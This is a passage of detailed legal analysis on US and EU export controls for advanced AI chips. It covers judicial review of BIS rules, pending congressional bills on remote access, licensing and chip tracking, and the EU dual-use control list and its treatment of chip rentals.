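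In *NRC v. Texas*, six Supreme Court justices rejected the *ultra vires* claim, worrying that such suits "could become an easy end-run" around the limits that Congress places on judicial review. They found that Texas and Fasken had presented an ordinary argument about statutory authority as something more serious, and repeated the D.C. Circuit's comparison of these claims to a Hail Mary pass, a desperate long throw in American football. *Supreme Court narrows path to challenge NRC decisions* (Farah, 2025) reports that at least two legal experts expected the ruling to limit *ultra vires* review more generally.

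The justices also reasoned that objectors could ask to join the licensing proceeding and go to court if the commission refused. Texas never asked to join. Fasken did, and the D.C. Circuit had already upheld the commission's refusal. This reasoning would not defeat most challenges to chip rules, because BIS offers no comparable proceeding to a company that objects to a new rule. The company's problem would be finding a specific prohibition that BIS had violated.

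### The argument from Loper Bright and major questions

*Esquel* and the FedEx case are from 2022, and the Supreme Court has since become less willing to accept agencies' views of their own powers. Opponents of broad chip controls can build an argument on this change:

1. Judges must decide for themselves what a statute means. *Loper Bright* (2024) overruled the 40-year-old *Chevron* doctrine, under which courts accepted an agency's reasonable reading of an ambiguous law.
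2. This applies to security agencies too. Miller & Chevalier notes that *Loper Bright*, like *Jarkesy*, made no explicit exception for them.
3. Older rulings do little to protect BIS. *Loper Bright* left past *Chevron* decisions in place, but Kelley Drye's *Supreme Court Overrules Chevron* observes that newer statutes have few of them, and ECRA dates from 2018.
4. The D.C. Circuit gave Commerce even more deference than *Chevron* did, so its 2022 decisions rest on a discredited approach.
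5. Controlling who may rent computing power around the world is the kind of extraordinary power that the major questions doctrine covers, and the phrase "in-country transfer" does not clearly grant it.
6. Courts should therefore reject BIS's broadest readings of ECRA.

*The National Security Consequences of the Major Questions Doctrine* warns that the doctrine endangers modern economic warfare because presidents rely on extremely broad grants of power from Congress to wage it. ECRA is one such grant.

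Most of the premises are sound, but the fourth has a serious gap. *Loper Bright* interpreted section 706 of the APA, which tells reviewing courts to "decide all relevant questions of law", and section 706 is one of the provisions that ECRA makes inapplicable. The Court also relied on the judiciary's traditional role, so opponents can argue that the principle applies beyond the APA. But in 2022 the D.C. Circuit used a test that was harder on challengers instead of *Chevron*. *Loper Bright* has widened the difference, because an ordinary plaintiff now gets the judge's own best reading of the law while an exporter still has to find a clear prohibition.

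The major questions doctrine faces the same obstacle. It can show at most that Congress did not clearly authorize an action, but an *ultra vires* claim requires showing that Congress clearly prohibited it. A plaintiff might answer that the government has no power to act without clear authorization, but *NRC v. Texas* makes that argument hard to win.

The government can also rely on the statute's wording. *Loper Bright* accepted that Congress may give an agency discretion, and Cremean (2025), in *AI Export Controls*, writes that policymakers deliberately drafted ECRA broadly, with emerging technologies and China in mind. This argument is good for chip thresholds, because Congress told Commerce to make a list and set no technical limits. It is weaker for rentals, because the statute defines "in-country transfer", and courts do not usually leave the meaning of a defined term to an agency's discretion.

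Courts deferred to the executive on foreign affairs before *Chevron*. In *Haig v. Agee* (1981), the Supreme Court read a passport law broadly because it touched on national security. Venable's *Impact of Loper Bright on International Trade Issues* predicts that foreign policy decisions will stay largely with the executive for similar reasons. Huang (2026) asks whether the *Loper Bright* approach should apply equally to every agency that claims a core presidential function, using the Treasury's expanding sanctions as the test case.

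The justices who take the doctrine seriously in foreign affairs may not treat all controls alike. A Lawfare article applies Justice Gorsuch's reasoning in *Learning Resources* to civilian export controls, starting with whether the president has any constitutional power of his own over the subject. The Constitution gives Congress the power to regulate foreign commerce, which helps opponents of the controls. The government would reply that keeping an H200 chip out of a Chinese weapons laboratory is a matter of defence, whatever its effect on trade.

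The *Loper Bright* argument is therefore most useful to a defendant. A company fighting a penalty over a rental in Johor could ask a judge to decide what "transfer" means. BIS's change of position since 2009 would count against the agency, because under *Loper Bright* courts give more weight to interpretations an agency has held consistently.

### Three possible plaintiffs

**An American chipmaker.** Suppose Nvidia sued over a rule that restricted one of its chips. It could easily show harm, as its losses from the H20 letter suggest. It could argue that BIS ignored ECRA's instructions on competitiveness, that the rule exceeded the statute, and perhaps that the government had taken its property without compensation. A court would probably find no clear prohibition in the statute on controlling powerful chips and dismiss the first two claims without considering whether the thresholds made sense.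 It would hear the property claim, but companies rarely win compensation when a regulation makes their inventory less valuable.

A suit over payments would have better prospects, because ECRA's ban on licence fees is the kind of specific prohibition *Kyne* requires. Lawfare argues that courts can review BIS's authority to charge fees despite the exemption. A judge would then have to decide what the ban covers, so this is the chipmaker's best chance of a ruling on the merits, provided that one with something to lose is willing to sue.

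**A foreign data centre operator.** The Johor operator would argue that renting out chips is not a transfer and that BIS has no power over a Malaysian company's services. This is a serious argument about how to interpret ECRA, but it looks weak as an *ultra vires* claim because nothing in ECRA forbids BIS to regulate rentals. A court could easily see it as an ordinary statutory argument presented as an *ultra vires* claim, which the Supreme Court has criticised. The operator probably has no constitutional claim either, unless it owns something in the United States.

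The operator would also have to sue at the right time. BIS has so far only threatened "future export restrictions" on operators that miss the February 2027 deadline, and a judge might consider a suit premature until BIS acts. If BIS fined the operator, the operator would get a hearing and could make its argument in full. But BIS could more easily put the operator on the Entity List or stop its next shipment, and neither step requires a hearing. An operator's lawsuit is therefore unlikely to produce a full ruling on what "transfer" means.

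Suppose an American start-up loses Chinese orders to Nvidia because its chip has a TPP of 22,000, slightly too high for the easier review that the H200 gets. The start-up might be allowed to sue, since courts often accept that losing sales to a favoured rival is a real injury. But section 4821 bars the claim that BIS set the limit arbitrarily. The start-up could still argue that BIS had denied it equal treatment under the Constitution, though that argument would fail if the government offered any rational reason for the limit.

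Of the three plaintiffs, a competitor that wanted to block Nvidia's licences would be the least likely to get a ruling on whether BIS followed the law. ECRA keeps licensing information confidential, so the competitor might not know what BIS had approved, and the statute does not clearly prohibit approvals.

BIS can also end a case by withdrawing the disputed order. The government withdrew the Anthropic directive before a customer, Legion, dropped its suit (Sawicki 2026, *Legal Tech Co. Drops Suit After Anthropic Embargo Is Lifted*).

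### The 1991 proposal and officials' caution

The exemption dates from the first comprehensive peacetime export law, in 1949. Congress justified it by saying that the law was meant to be a temporary extension of wartime measures and was closely connected with foreign policy and national security.

In 1991 the Administrative Conference of the United States (ACUS), a federal body that advises on agency procedure, recommended repealing the exemption of export controls from the APA. It pointed out that export controls had lasted for more than 40 years and that much of Commerce's work resembled ordinary licensing. The APA already had exceptions for military and foreign affairs rules and for decisions that the law leaves to an agency's discretion. ACUS proposed sending all cases to one court, the Federal Circuit, which would develop expertise and apply the normal standards while giving officials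 a lot of latitude. Exporters or their lawyers would see as much of the classified evidence against a licence as security allowed.

Congress did the opposite in 2018, keeping the exemption even as it made the export statute permanent. That removed one reason for the exemption, that the law was temporary. The remaining reason, national security, is reasonable for a decision that depends on secret intelligence about a buyer. It is much less persuasive for a published rule about the meaning of "transfer", which a judge could interpret without seeing any intelligence.

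ACUS also said that weak review had left Commerce with "little incentive to provide generally accessible explanations for its actions". The law required the department to give written reasons when it refused a licence, but those reasons were often minimal, and exporters struggled to predict the next decision. There are recent parallels. For example, BIS did not identify the prohibition that long-standing rentals would violate after the November 2026 rule.

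Lawyers at an agency subject to ordinary judicial review have to consider whether a judge would agree with their reading of the law and find enough evidence in the record. BIS's lawyers often need to consider only whether a statute clearly forbids the action. This makes it easier for BIS to adopt an aggressive interpretation, and resistance then comes mainly from other departments, Congress and foreign governments.

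BIS still shows some legal caution. It sought comments on the October 2022 chip rule and changed parts of it, although no court could have made it do so. After winning the *Esquel* case, it amended its regulations to state that protecting human rights is a ground for listing a company (Thompson Hine, *BIS Amends EAR to Explicitly Include Protection of Human Rights*, 2023). Moloney (2025) wants BIS to go further and cite the specific ECRA provisions behind its security concerns. Clear reasons would also help BIS in an enforcement case, where a company can contest the agency's reading of the law and a judge may not defer to it.

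## When the United States needs a new statute

Courts rarely overturn what BIS does under ECRA, so officials can often restrict a chip without waiting for Congress. Members of Congress have still introduced a run of chip bills, for four different reasons:

- To add a power that the executive lacks. The Remote Access Security Act would let BIS require licences for access to computing power directly.
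- To remove doubt about a power that the executive probably has. The COINS Act did this in 2025 for investment rules that had depended on IEEPA.
- To compel or forbid the use of an existing power. The AI OVERWATCH Act would stop Commerce approving some sales to China, the GAIN AI Act would have put American buyers first, the Chip Security Act would require location checks, and the MATCH Act would tighten limits on chipmaking machines.
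- To fund or punish. The Stop Stealing Our Chips Act would pay informants out of fines.

When Congress rejects a bill, officials can still voluntarily do what it would have required if existing law allows it, as BIS did with much of the GAIN AI Act. They can't use any new powers the bill would have given them.

### The Remote Access Security Act

The House first passed a version of the Remote Access Security Act in September 2024, but it stalled in the Senate. Mike Lawler, a New York Republican, reintroduced it in April 2025 as H.R. 2683, and the House passed it on 12 January 2026 by 369 votes to 22, according to Latham & Watkins' *What the Remote Access Security Act Means for Export Controls Compliance Programs* (2026).

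The full text is in the Congressional Record's *Remote Access Security Act* (2026). It defines remote access as access that meets all of these conditions:

1. A foreign person gains access to an item subject to US jurisdiction.
2. The person does so through a network connection, such as the internet or a cloud service.
3. The person is somewhere other than where the item physically is.
4. The access is "purposeful, knowing, reckless, or negligent".
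5. The Commerce Secretary determines that use of the item "could pose a serious risk" to national security or foreign policy.

BIS reasoned in its old advisory opinions that a cloud customer receives no commodity. That would no longer matter under this definition, because access is enough. The fourth condition is awkwardly drafted because it describes the foreign user's state of mind, when usually the cloud company, not the user, would need to know whether to apply for a licence.

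H.R. 2683 would insert the new term throughout ECRA. The main changes are to three sections of Title 50:

| Section | ECRA today | Change in H.R. 2683 |
|---|---|---|
| 4801, definitions | Defines export, reexport and in-country transfer | Adds a definition of remote access |
| 4812, what the president may control | Exports, reexports and in-country transfers of items, and certain activities of US persons | Adds foreign persons' remote access to items subject to US jurisdiction |
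| 4815, licensing | A procedure for licensing exports, reexports and in-country transfers | Extends the procedure to remote access, including the provision of it |

Under the bill, BIS could also punish a violator by cutting off its remote access to US items, much as it can now take away a company's right to export. But the bill would also apply the limit in section 4813(b) to remote access. That section keeps Commerce from using ECRA to control information that IEEPA protects, which could help a company that hosts an AI model and objects to a ban on foreign users.

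### What the bill would add to the November 2026 rule

BIS's remote access rule already requires licences for many rentals at foreign data centres, by treating a new use of an exported chip as an in-country transfer. H.R. 2683 would give BIS power over five things that the rule does not cover or covers only doubtfully:

- Chips in the United States. The rule applies only to chips abroad, so a Chinese company can still rent H200s in Virginia. The bill has no such limit.
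- Other customers. The rule concerns companies with headquarters or an ultimate parent in Macau or a D:5 country. The bill covers any foreign person, including a Swiss or Indian company.
- Other items. The rule is about listed AI chips, the servers that contain them, and related software and technology. The bill covers anything subject to US jurisdiction, which includes Nvidia's H20, chip-design software and perhaps AI models.
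- Smaller amounts. The rule applies above 12,000,000 aggregate TPP, or 758 H200s. BIS could choose that figure under the bill too, but it could also require a licence for a single chip.
- Rentals that began before the rule. BIS has trouble explaining how a rental that started in 2025 became a transfer on 19 November 2026. If access itself needs a licence, it does not matter when the rental began or whether the chip's use has changed.

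These controls would not take effect until BIS wrote regulations setting out the items, licence requirements and standards for reviewing applications, as Latham & Watkins explain. The Secretary would also have to make the finding about serious risk, which ECRA does not require for an in-country transfer. Operators could then argue that Congress had put rentals under the new provision alone, and that BIS could not keep using its transfer theory to avoid the finding. BIS could answer most of that objection by making the finding for AI chips, which would not be hard given what it has already published about them.

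The bill would also weaken two objections to BIS's present position. The major questions doctrine requires clear authorisation from Congress, and a court could hardly say that this was missing for control of cloud access. The bill would also leave less ambiguity for a judge to resolve in line with international law.

Michael Baumgartner, a cosponsor of H.R. 2683, told the House that remote access meant access by people from China, Russia, Iran and North Korea, according to the Congressional Record. That description fits the Senate bill, but H.R. 2683 does not list any countries.

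### The Senate text and where it stands

Senators Dave McCormick, a Republican, and Ron Wyden, a Democrat, introduced their version, S. 3519, in December 2025. According to the think tank IAPS's *Remote Access Security Act (RASA)*, the bill is narrower in three ways. It covers only items on the Commerce Control List, and only governments, companies and people tied to China (including Hong Kong and Macau), Russia, Iran or North Korea. The access must also come through "infrastructure as a service", in which the customer rents basic computing resources and runs its own software on them.

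A Chinese company could avoid the last condition by using a managed service, in which the cloud company runs the machines and the customer supplies the data and training instructions. The customer would still end up with the same trained model, so IAPS recommends that the Senate add platform services to the definition. This seems right if the aim is to control training, since the two services differ mainly in who maintains the software.

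The Senate bill, S. 3519, would let BIS regulate chips in Virginia and small rentals, which the November 2026 rule does not cover. But the rule covers customers from all 22 countries in group D:5, so it applies to a company in Belarus, which the bill would not cover.

The difference between the House and Senate texts matters most for AI models. IAPS read the House definition as covering software used over the internet, which would include a hosted chatbot. The June 2026 directive on Anthropic's models ran into difficulty because a foreign user never receives the model's weights. Under H.R. 2683, the government could argue that the user has access to the model as an item, wherever the weights are. It would still have to address section 4813(b) and whether Congress meant to let BIS require licenses for ordinary conversations with an AI system.

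The Senate has not passed either bill, and both lapse when the current Congress ends on 3 January 2027, but their main idea may survive in other legislation. Maggie Eastland reported in early December, in *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia, chip sales*, that the AI OVERWATCH Act now includes provisions, backed by McCormick, to keep Chinese AI firms from using advanced chips remotely in overseas data centres. Congressional leaders have agreed to put that act into the National Defense Authorization Act, the annual defence policy bill, which has passed every year for half a century. Negotiators had not released the final text. If the provisions cover only overseas data centres, as this description suggests, they would leave the Virginia gap open and mainly remove doubt about the rule BIS has already issued.

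### Whether asking for a bill concedes the point

Opponents of the remote access rule can argue that officials do not ask Congress for a power they already have. As some evidence for this, WilmerHale reports that BIS "had advocated for the passage" of the Remote Access Security Act. When McCormick introduced the Senate bill, he said that foreign users could train AI models on chips under US jurisdiction and that BIS "has no authority to require a license" (Office of Senator Dave McCormick, *Senators McCormick and Wyden Introduces Remote Access Security Act*, 2025). Lawler told the House that physical export controls "do not apply to remote access".

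Other supporters chose more careful words. Gabe Amo, who managed the House debate for the Democrats, said the law did not "explicitly" cover remote access. John Moolenaar, the chairman of the House committee on China, said the bill "makes it clear" that export control law covers cloud computing. Both could have believed that BIS already had the power but that a court might disagree.

Courts give little weight to what current legislators say about a law that an earlier Congress passed, so McCormick's statement is weak evidence about ECRA. BIS's support for the bill is better evidence, because BIS administers ECRA.

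The Supreme Court has drawn different conclusions from bills that did not pass. In *Youngstown Sheet & Tube Co. v. Sawyer* (1952), it held that President Truman could not seize steel mills to prevent a strike during the Korean War. Several justices stressed that Congress had considered and rejected a seizure power in 1947. But Truman did not claim that any statute authorised the seizure, whereas BIS relies on ECRA's words about in-country transfers. Congress also has not refused BIS power over remote access. The House voted for it twice, and the Senate never voted on it.

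*FDA v. Brown & Williamson Tobacco Corp.* (2000) is closer. The Food and Drug Administration had said for decades that it could not regulate tobacco as customarily marketed, then claimed in 1996 that it could. Congress had considered bills to give it that power but passed none. The Court ruled against the agency by five votes to four. It relied on six tobacco laws that Congress had passed since 1965, knowing of the agency's position, and expressly declined to rely on the failed bills.

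Opponents of the rule can make a similar argument. BIS said in 2009 and again in 2014 that it lacked power over computing services, and Congress did not mention those services when it passed ECRA in 2018. The parallel is incomplete, because ECRA is a general law and Congress did not build a separate scheme for cloud computing around BIS's opinions. Those opinions also addressed whether a cloud provider exports anything to its customer, not whether an operator changes a chip's end use by taking on new customers.

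In *Pension Benefit Guaranty Corp. v. LTV Corp.* (1990), the Court explained that failed bills are poor evidence because Congress may leave a bill unpassed when members oppose it, run out of time, or think existing law already does what the bill would do. Each reason could apply to some senators here. The Court may be more receptive to failed bills in a major questions case. When it rejected a climate rule in *West Virginia v. EPA* (2022), it noted that Congress had repeatedly declined to adopt similar programmes. Such a history would help an operator with an ordinary claim more than one that has to show a clear statutory prohibition. Changji Esquel had to show such a prohibition, so a failed bill did not help it.

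The government's best reply is that Congress often legislates to confirm what the executive is already doing. For example, the Treasury's investment rules were in force before Congress recently passed the COINS Act. Still, a company deciding whether to build a data centre, or a BIS lawyer deciding whether to bring a penalty case, has good reason to prefer a clear statute to a plausible argument that existing powers apply.

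The concession argument would become stronger if Congress passed the remote access provisions, because courts usually presume that an amendment changes the law. An operator that BIS penalised for a rental from 2025 could argue that BIS had no power over such rentals until Congress passed the provisions. Courts accept that some amendments merely clarify existing law, especially when Congress says so, but H.R. 2683 contains no such statement. Adding one to the defence bill would protect BIS's older claims, including its view that the 2023 rule already covered data centres with a Chinese company as their main user.

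### The AI OVERWATCH Act

The AI OVERWATCH Act is meant to control how BIS uses its existing power over exports to China, and it would add little to that power.

The House version, H.R. 6875, began in December 2025 as the *AI OVERWATCH Act* (2025). As introduced, it would require a licence to supply a covered chip to any company that is located or headquartered in a country of concern, or that has its ultimate parent there. BIS could not issue a general licence for such sales. At least 30 days before approving a licence, BIS would have to send two congressional committees the application and certify, among other things, that enforceable safeguards would keep the buyer from supporting China's military or intelligence services.

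A licence could go ahead unless Congress enacted a joint resolution blocking it within the 30 days. If the president vetoed the resolution, Congress would have to override him by a two-thirds majority in both chambers before the 30 days ran out. Brian Mast, the bill's sponsor, compared his plan to the rules for foreign sales of military equipment. Experience with those rules suggests the check would be weak. In 2019 President Trump vetoed three resolutions against arms sales to Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates, and the Senate failed to override him.

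The mandatory parts of the bill would constrain a president more. In January 2026 the House Foreign Affairs Committee voted 42 to 2 for an amended text that would require a licence for chips above one threshold and bar Commerce from approving chips above a higher one (Roll Call, *Chip export bill advances in House Foreign Affairs*, 2026). The bill was meant to restrict the president, and David Sacks, then the White House adviser on AI, opposed it and endorsed a post complaining that it would do so.

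The Senate's *AI OVERWATCH Act* (2026), S. 4456, as Jim Banks and five other senators introduced it in April, would class a chip as "restricted" if its TPP was at least 21,000, or if it combined a TPP of at least 1,600 with a performance density of at least 21. Nvidia's B200, with a TPP of 36,000, would be restricted. The H200 meets neither test, so it would only need a licence. But a chip that first went on sale after 1 January 2026 would be restricted at a TPP of 4,800, so Nvidia could not release a new chip for China with the H200's performance.

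The Senate text also covered chips with a memory bandwidth of at least 1,400 gigabytes a second. The H20's bandwidth is 4,000 gigabytes a second, so it would need a licence by law, not just under a letter that BIS could withdraw.

The bill would have cancelled existing licences for sales to China and similar countries, and barred new ones until Commerce and other departments gave Congress a strategy for competing with China in AI. Cancellation could affect many chips. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) describes records showing that Commerce had approved nearly 880,000 Nvidia and AMD chips for Chinese buyers by 11 May. None had shipped by then.

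Senators softened the text over the summer. The Senate's defence bill shortened a ban on chips such as Nvidia's Blackwells, which include the B200, from two years to 18 months, according to *Chips bills poised for NDAA ride*, a July 2026 news report on Senator Jim Banks's website. For less advanced chips, Commerce would have to certify that exports would not reduce American supply, divert factory capacity abroad or let unauthorised parties use the chips remotely (WBIW, *Sen. Banks secures AI OVERWATCH Act in Senate NDAA*, 2026). Those conditions closely follow BIS's January 2026 policy on the H200.

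Reports disagree about the version of the bill that Congress is about to see. Eastland reports a ban of at least 18 months on selling Blackwell-class chips to China and other countries of concern, while Lau and colleagues describe a permanent ban on the most advanced chips. Both could be partly right if the final bill sets different rules for different chips.

BIS could use its existing powers to do nearly everything here except restrain the president. It can refuse every Blackwell application, revoke licences, require certifications and send them to Congress voluntarily. But it cannot guarantee that its next decision will be the same, as the 2025 reversal on the H20 showed. Supporters who like Trump's current refusal to allow Blackwell sales to China want a statute because they do not trust the refusal to last.

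A statute saying that Commerce "shall deny" a licence would also contain the clear prohibition that courts look for when a company claims that BIS exceeded its powers. But a rival chipmaker might never learn that a licence had been approved, so the notices to Congress would be the more practical check.

### Priority for American buyers

Banks's earlier bill, the GAIN AI Act, would have required sellers to make advanced chips available to American companies before exporting them to China or other adversaries. The Senate passed it in 2025 as part of the defence bill. Nvidia led a lobbying campaign against it with White House support, and Congress left it out of the final law.

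BIS then did much of what the bill would have required. Under its January 2026 policy, an exporter that wants the easier review for an H200 must certify that there is enough supply for US customers, allowing for normal delivery times, and that the order will not divert factory capacity from American users (Bureau of Industry and Security). The cap on shipments to China and Macau serves the same aim. Banks's office says the rule incorporated the core principles of his act. BIS could do this under its existing powers because exports to China already needed a licence and it can attach conditions to licences.

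Existing powers might not be enough to give American buyers a broader preference. Suppose Commerce wanted Nvidia to fill American orders before German ones. Most sales to Germany need no licence, so Commerce would first have to impose a licence requirement on an ally. The Export Administration Act of 1979 expressly allowed controls to protect the domestic economy from shortages. ECRA's statement of policy leaves that purpose out, so Commerce would have to justify the preference as a matter of national security. The Defense Production Act of 1950 lets the president give orders priority only if they serve the national defence. A general right for American companies to buy first would need a new statute.

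### Tracking chips and catching smugglers

The Chip Security Act, H.R. 3447, is meant to stop chip smuggling. *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* (Rehman, 2026) quotes the version that the House Foreign Affairs Committee approved in March 2026. Within a year of enactment, Commerce would have to require a "chip security mechanism" on covered chips sent abroad, so that officials could check for diversion. The mechanism could be software that reports a chip's location, a hardware feature or a programme of periodic inspections. The bill would also require manufacturers to report credible information about diversion (Asianet Newsable, *US House panel passes Chip Security Act to curb semiconductor smuggling*).

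Rehman, who has no legal training, objects that a company could move incriminating items elsewhere before a periodic inspection, and that the deadlines are too long. The first objection is fair, given that the quoted text does not require surprise visits. Commerce would choose the mechanism, though, so it could still require them.

Commerce could also require location checks without the bill. It can make them a condition of any licence, and ECRA lets it require other compliance measures. For chips going to countries where no licence is needed, BIS would have to write a new requirement, but it already has jurisdiction over listed AI chips worldwide. The November 2026 rule uses a similar technique, requiring monthly reports on shipments to American-owned data centres in Malaysia. The bill would oblige Commerce to require location checks by a deadline.

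The chip industry had argued that tracking was untested and might not be feasible. On 30 November, when the bill was close to being included in the defence package, Nvidia announced that it would require some overseas companies that rent out its chips to install software that can track the chips for US government audits. The threat of a statute seems to have achieved part of the bill's aim. But Nvidia can abandon its own policy more easily than a legal duty, and the policy does not bind AMD.

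The MATCH Act would similarly direct BIS to use a power it already claims. It would give American officials a period to negotiate with allies over sales of chipmaking machines to China, then direct the administration to impose controls on foreign suppliers. BIS asserted jurisdiction over many of those machines in 2024 but exempted exports from the Netherlands and Japan, so it could end the exemption without a new law. According to Eastland, the latest draft would let companies such as the Dutch toolmaker ASML service restricted machines in China with American permission. An earlier draft would have banned that work outright.

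The Stop Stealing Our Chips Act is the clearest example of a measure that BIS cannot adopt by itself. The Senate has passed it, and *Chips smuggling bill clears US Senate* describes its terms. An informant whose original information led to a successful case could receive 10 to 30 percent of the fines collected. BIS would have to investigate credible reports within 60 days, and employers could not dismiss or harass workers who lawfully reported violations. BIS can already take tips and open investigations, but the fines it collects normally go to the Treasury, and an agency needs permission from Congress to spend them. An informant's share of a fine as large as Applied Materials' $252 million would be about $25 million to $76 million.

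## European law: the EU list, national lists and public security

The foreign company with the most to lose from the MATCH Act is probably ASML, the Dutch maker of lithography machines, which print circuit patterns on silicon. ASML already needs a licence from the Dutch government to sell many of its machines to China. The government requires these licences under a European Union regulation, which gives national officials less freedom than ECRA gives BIS. The EU's 27 member states share one control list. National authorities issue the licences, but a government can control items outside the list only for reasons the regulation accepts.

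### Four ways to require a licence

The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2021/821* (2021) applies directly in every member state. It covers dual-use goods, software and technology, which it defines in much the same way as ECRA. Its second chapter, reprinted in Respectus' *EU* (2024), contains four tests, and an exporter needs a licence if any of them is met:

1. Article 3: the item is on the common list, Annex I. The exporter then needs a licence for every destination outside the EU.
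2. Article 4, the catch-all control: the item is unlisted, but the authorities have told the exporter that it may be intended for weapons of mass destruction or the missiles that carry them, for a military end use in a country under an arms embargo, or as a part for military goods that someone exported illegally.
3. Article 9: a member state has decided to control an unlisted item for reasons of public security or human rights, for example by putting it on a national list.
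4. Article 10: another member state has the item on its published national list, and the exporter's own authorities have told it that the item may be intended for a use that raises public security or human rights concerns.

Annex I had no entry based on AI performance until November 2025. Its older entry for "neural network integrated circuits" has no performance threshold and does not obviously cover a general-purpose processor such as a GPU.

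Article 4 works much like an "is informed" letter but covers a narrower set of uses. A Dutch distributor could not send even an unlisted chip to a foreign nuclear weapons laboratory once officials had warned it. An exporter that already knows of such a use must report it and let the authorities decide.

The regulation's military end-use control is hard to apply to China. EU leaders stopped arms sales to China through a political declaration in 1989, after the Tiananmen Square killings. The regulation counts only embargoes imposed by a formal EU decision or common position, by the Organization for Security and Co-operation in Europe, or by a binding UN resolution, so the control probably doesn't cover China. Even for a country that qualifies, "military end use" means building a product into listed military goods or using it to develop, make or maintain them. An army's use of H200s to plan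 its logistics would not clearly meet that definition.

Article 9 lets a government control a chip for reasons of public security or human rights without identifying a particular weapon or user. In *Werner* and *Leifer*, two 1995 cases about German export licences, the EU's Court of Justice held that public security covers external as well as internal security, and that a serious disturbance to foreign relations can threaten it. Controls on a chip that might strengthen a hostile army fit this definition fairly easily. A government cannot use the definition to protect a domestic manufacturer from competition, because EU law does not accept purely economic aims as reasons of public security.

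Finland has used this power for AI chips. Its national list dates from September 2024 and, according to the Ministry for Foreign Affairs' *Update to EU control list of dual-use items enters into force*, still has its own entry for them, with different terms from the EU's. If both entries cover a chip, the exporter uses the EU number. The Finnish entry remains relevant for chips that the EU list does not cover.

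A Swedish company exporting one of those chips would not automatically need a licence. Article 10 lets Sweden use Finland's list to require one, but Swedish officials must first tell the company that its particular export raises a concern. Governments could not use this procedure until the Commission published the national lists together, which it first did in October 2023 (European Studies Unit, 2023). Few countries have contributed lists. *EU publishes compilation of national dual-use control lists* (Lester, 2026) describes lists from Spain, the Netherlands and Finland, of which only Finland's covers GPUs.

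### How the EU got around Russia's veto

When the Commission updates Annex I, it normally copies what international groups such as the Wassenaar Arrangement have agreed. Wassenaar decides by consensus, and Russia is a member. Mondaq's *EU updates dual use export control list* says Russia has consistently vetoed additions to Wassenaar's list since it invaded Ukraine in 2022. The EU could still update the entries on which Wassenaar agreed, but it had no agreed text to copy for AI chips or quantum computers. Some member states wrote their own lists, so the same product could need an export licence in Finland but not in Portugal.

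In a January 2024 white paper, the Commission proposed adding the items blocked in the international groups for the whole EU at once. It added them through *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2025/2003* (2025), which took effect on 15 November 2025. The new entries are numbered in the 500s to distinguish them from those the international groups have agreed.

The legal argument depends on Article 17 of the 2021 regulation, which lets the Commission amend the list in line with commitments that member states "have accepted as members of" the international groups:

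1. Article 17 refers to commitments that governments have accepted. It does not refer to lists that Wassenaar has adopted.
2. On 23 May 2025 the member states told the Commission that they had all accepted further commitments, "also as members of the Wassenaar Arrangement".
3. The Commission could therefore add the items, as the European Commission explained in its memorandum on the regulation, even though Wassenaar had not yet done so.

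An exporter could object to the second step by arguing that a promise Russia blocked at Wassenaar is really a promise among EU governments. If such a promise is enough to add an item to the EU list, the member states can add anything they like by joint declaration, and the reference to international groups hardly limits the Commission.

The Commission's reading is defensible for the 2025 items, because Article 17 refers to what member states have accepted, and the European Studies Unit's *Publication of the updated Annex I to Regulation 2021/821 for 2025* describes the items as ones on which the international groups could not agree unanimously. The reading would be harder to defend for a product that nobody had ever proposed to Wassenaar. Any one member state could also apparently have stopped the Commission from adding the 2025 items, since it relied on all 27 governments having accepted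 the commitments.

The European Parliament and the Council, which represents the member states' governments, had two months to object to the regulation, and neither did. Hogan Lovells' *EU updates dual-use control list* calls the update a shift in export control policy. No exporter appears to have asked a court to annul the regulation.

### Which chips are on the EU list

The 2025 entry, 3A501.a.16, covers chips with a TPP of at least 6,000. It uses the American formula, but one of the regulation's examples is wrong. In that example, a chip reaches 6,000 with 300 trillion 16-bit operations a second. Under the formula, that chip scores only 4,800 and would need 375 trillion operations a second to reach 6,000. Nvidia's A100 performs 312 trillion, so it was listed under the example but not under the formula. The formula is the better guide because the example only illustrates it.

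The Commission lowered the threshold for some chips in a second update, which took effect on 20 November 2026. The list now also covers chips with a TPP from 1,600 up to 6,000 if they are designed for data centres and have a performance density of at least 5.92. National Law Review's *EU export control list update* reports that the member states had accepted another set of commitments in April.

| Nvidia chip | TPP | Performance density | US list since October 2023 | EU list, November 2025 | EU list, November 2026 |
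|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| H200 | 15,832 | 19.4 | Listed | Listed | Listed |
| RTX 4090 (gaming) | about 5,300 | about 8.7 | Listed | Not listed | Not listed |
| A100 | 4,992 | 6.0 | Listed | Not listed | Listed |
| H20 | 2,368 | 2.9 | Not listed | Not listed | Not listed |

The figures of 1,600 and 5.92 are the same ones BIS chose in 2023, so the EU and American lists are now much closer. But the American list requires a licence mainly for countries that raise security concerns, while the EU list applies worldwide, with exceptions. Under a standing authorisation called EU001, exporters can generally ship to nine places, including Japan, the United Kingdom and the United States, without applying for a licence each time. Brazil is not one of the nine, so sending an H200 there from Germany requires an individual licence or another authorisation.

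The EU has no general presumption of denial for AI chips going to China. National officials weigh their international obligations, their foreign and security policy, the intended use and the risk that the buyer will pass the goods on. EU sanctions, however, generally prohibit selling Russia anything in Annex I, so when the Commission added the chips to that list, it also banned their sale to Russia.

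### Renting chips in Europe

The regulation defines an export as goods leaving the EU's customs territory, or software or technology being sent electronically to a destination outside it. If a data centre in Finland rents H200s to a company in Shenzhen, the chips stay in Finland and the results sent abroad are not normally listed technology, so the rental is not an export.

The definition of export does include "making available" listed software or technology electronically to people outside the EU. A European company that let foreign customers run listed chip-design software on its servers might therefore be exporting it, even if they could not download it. That reading would go further than BIS's old advisory opinions on hosted software. The regulation's preamble mentions "transmissions to a cloud" and calls for simpler licences or common interpretations for them, but that passage is about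 people sending controlled information to a cloud, not the sale of computing power.

Two other sets of rules, on brokering and technical assistance, cover services. Brokering means arranging or carrying out a sale of dual-use items between two countries outside the EU, as when a dealer in Frankfurt arranges for H200s to go from Taiwan to China. It doesn't include renting out chips in a data centre. The technical assistance rules fit renting better, because their definition ends with "any other technical service". A national authority could argue that running a customer's training job on listed chips is a technical service related to those chips.

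Even if that argument succeeded, the operator would need a licence only if the service was for a use listed in Article 4, such as missile development, and either the authorities had told the operator so or the operator had reported the use itself. Member states can extend the rules to operators that merely suspect such a use. They cannot use Article 9 to control all large rentals to Chinese companies, because that article covers only exports of items. The EU would probably need new legislation to adopt something like the American threshold of 12,000,000 aggregate TPP.

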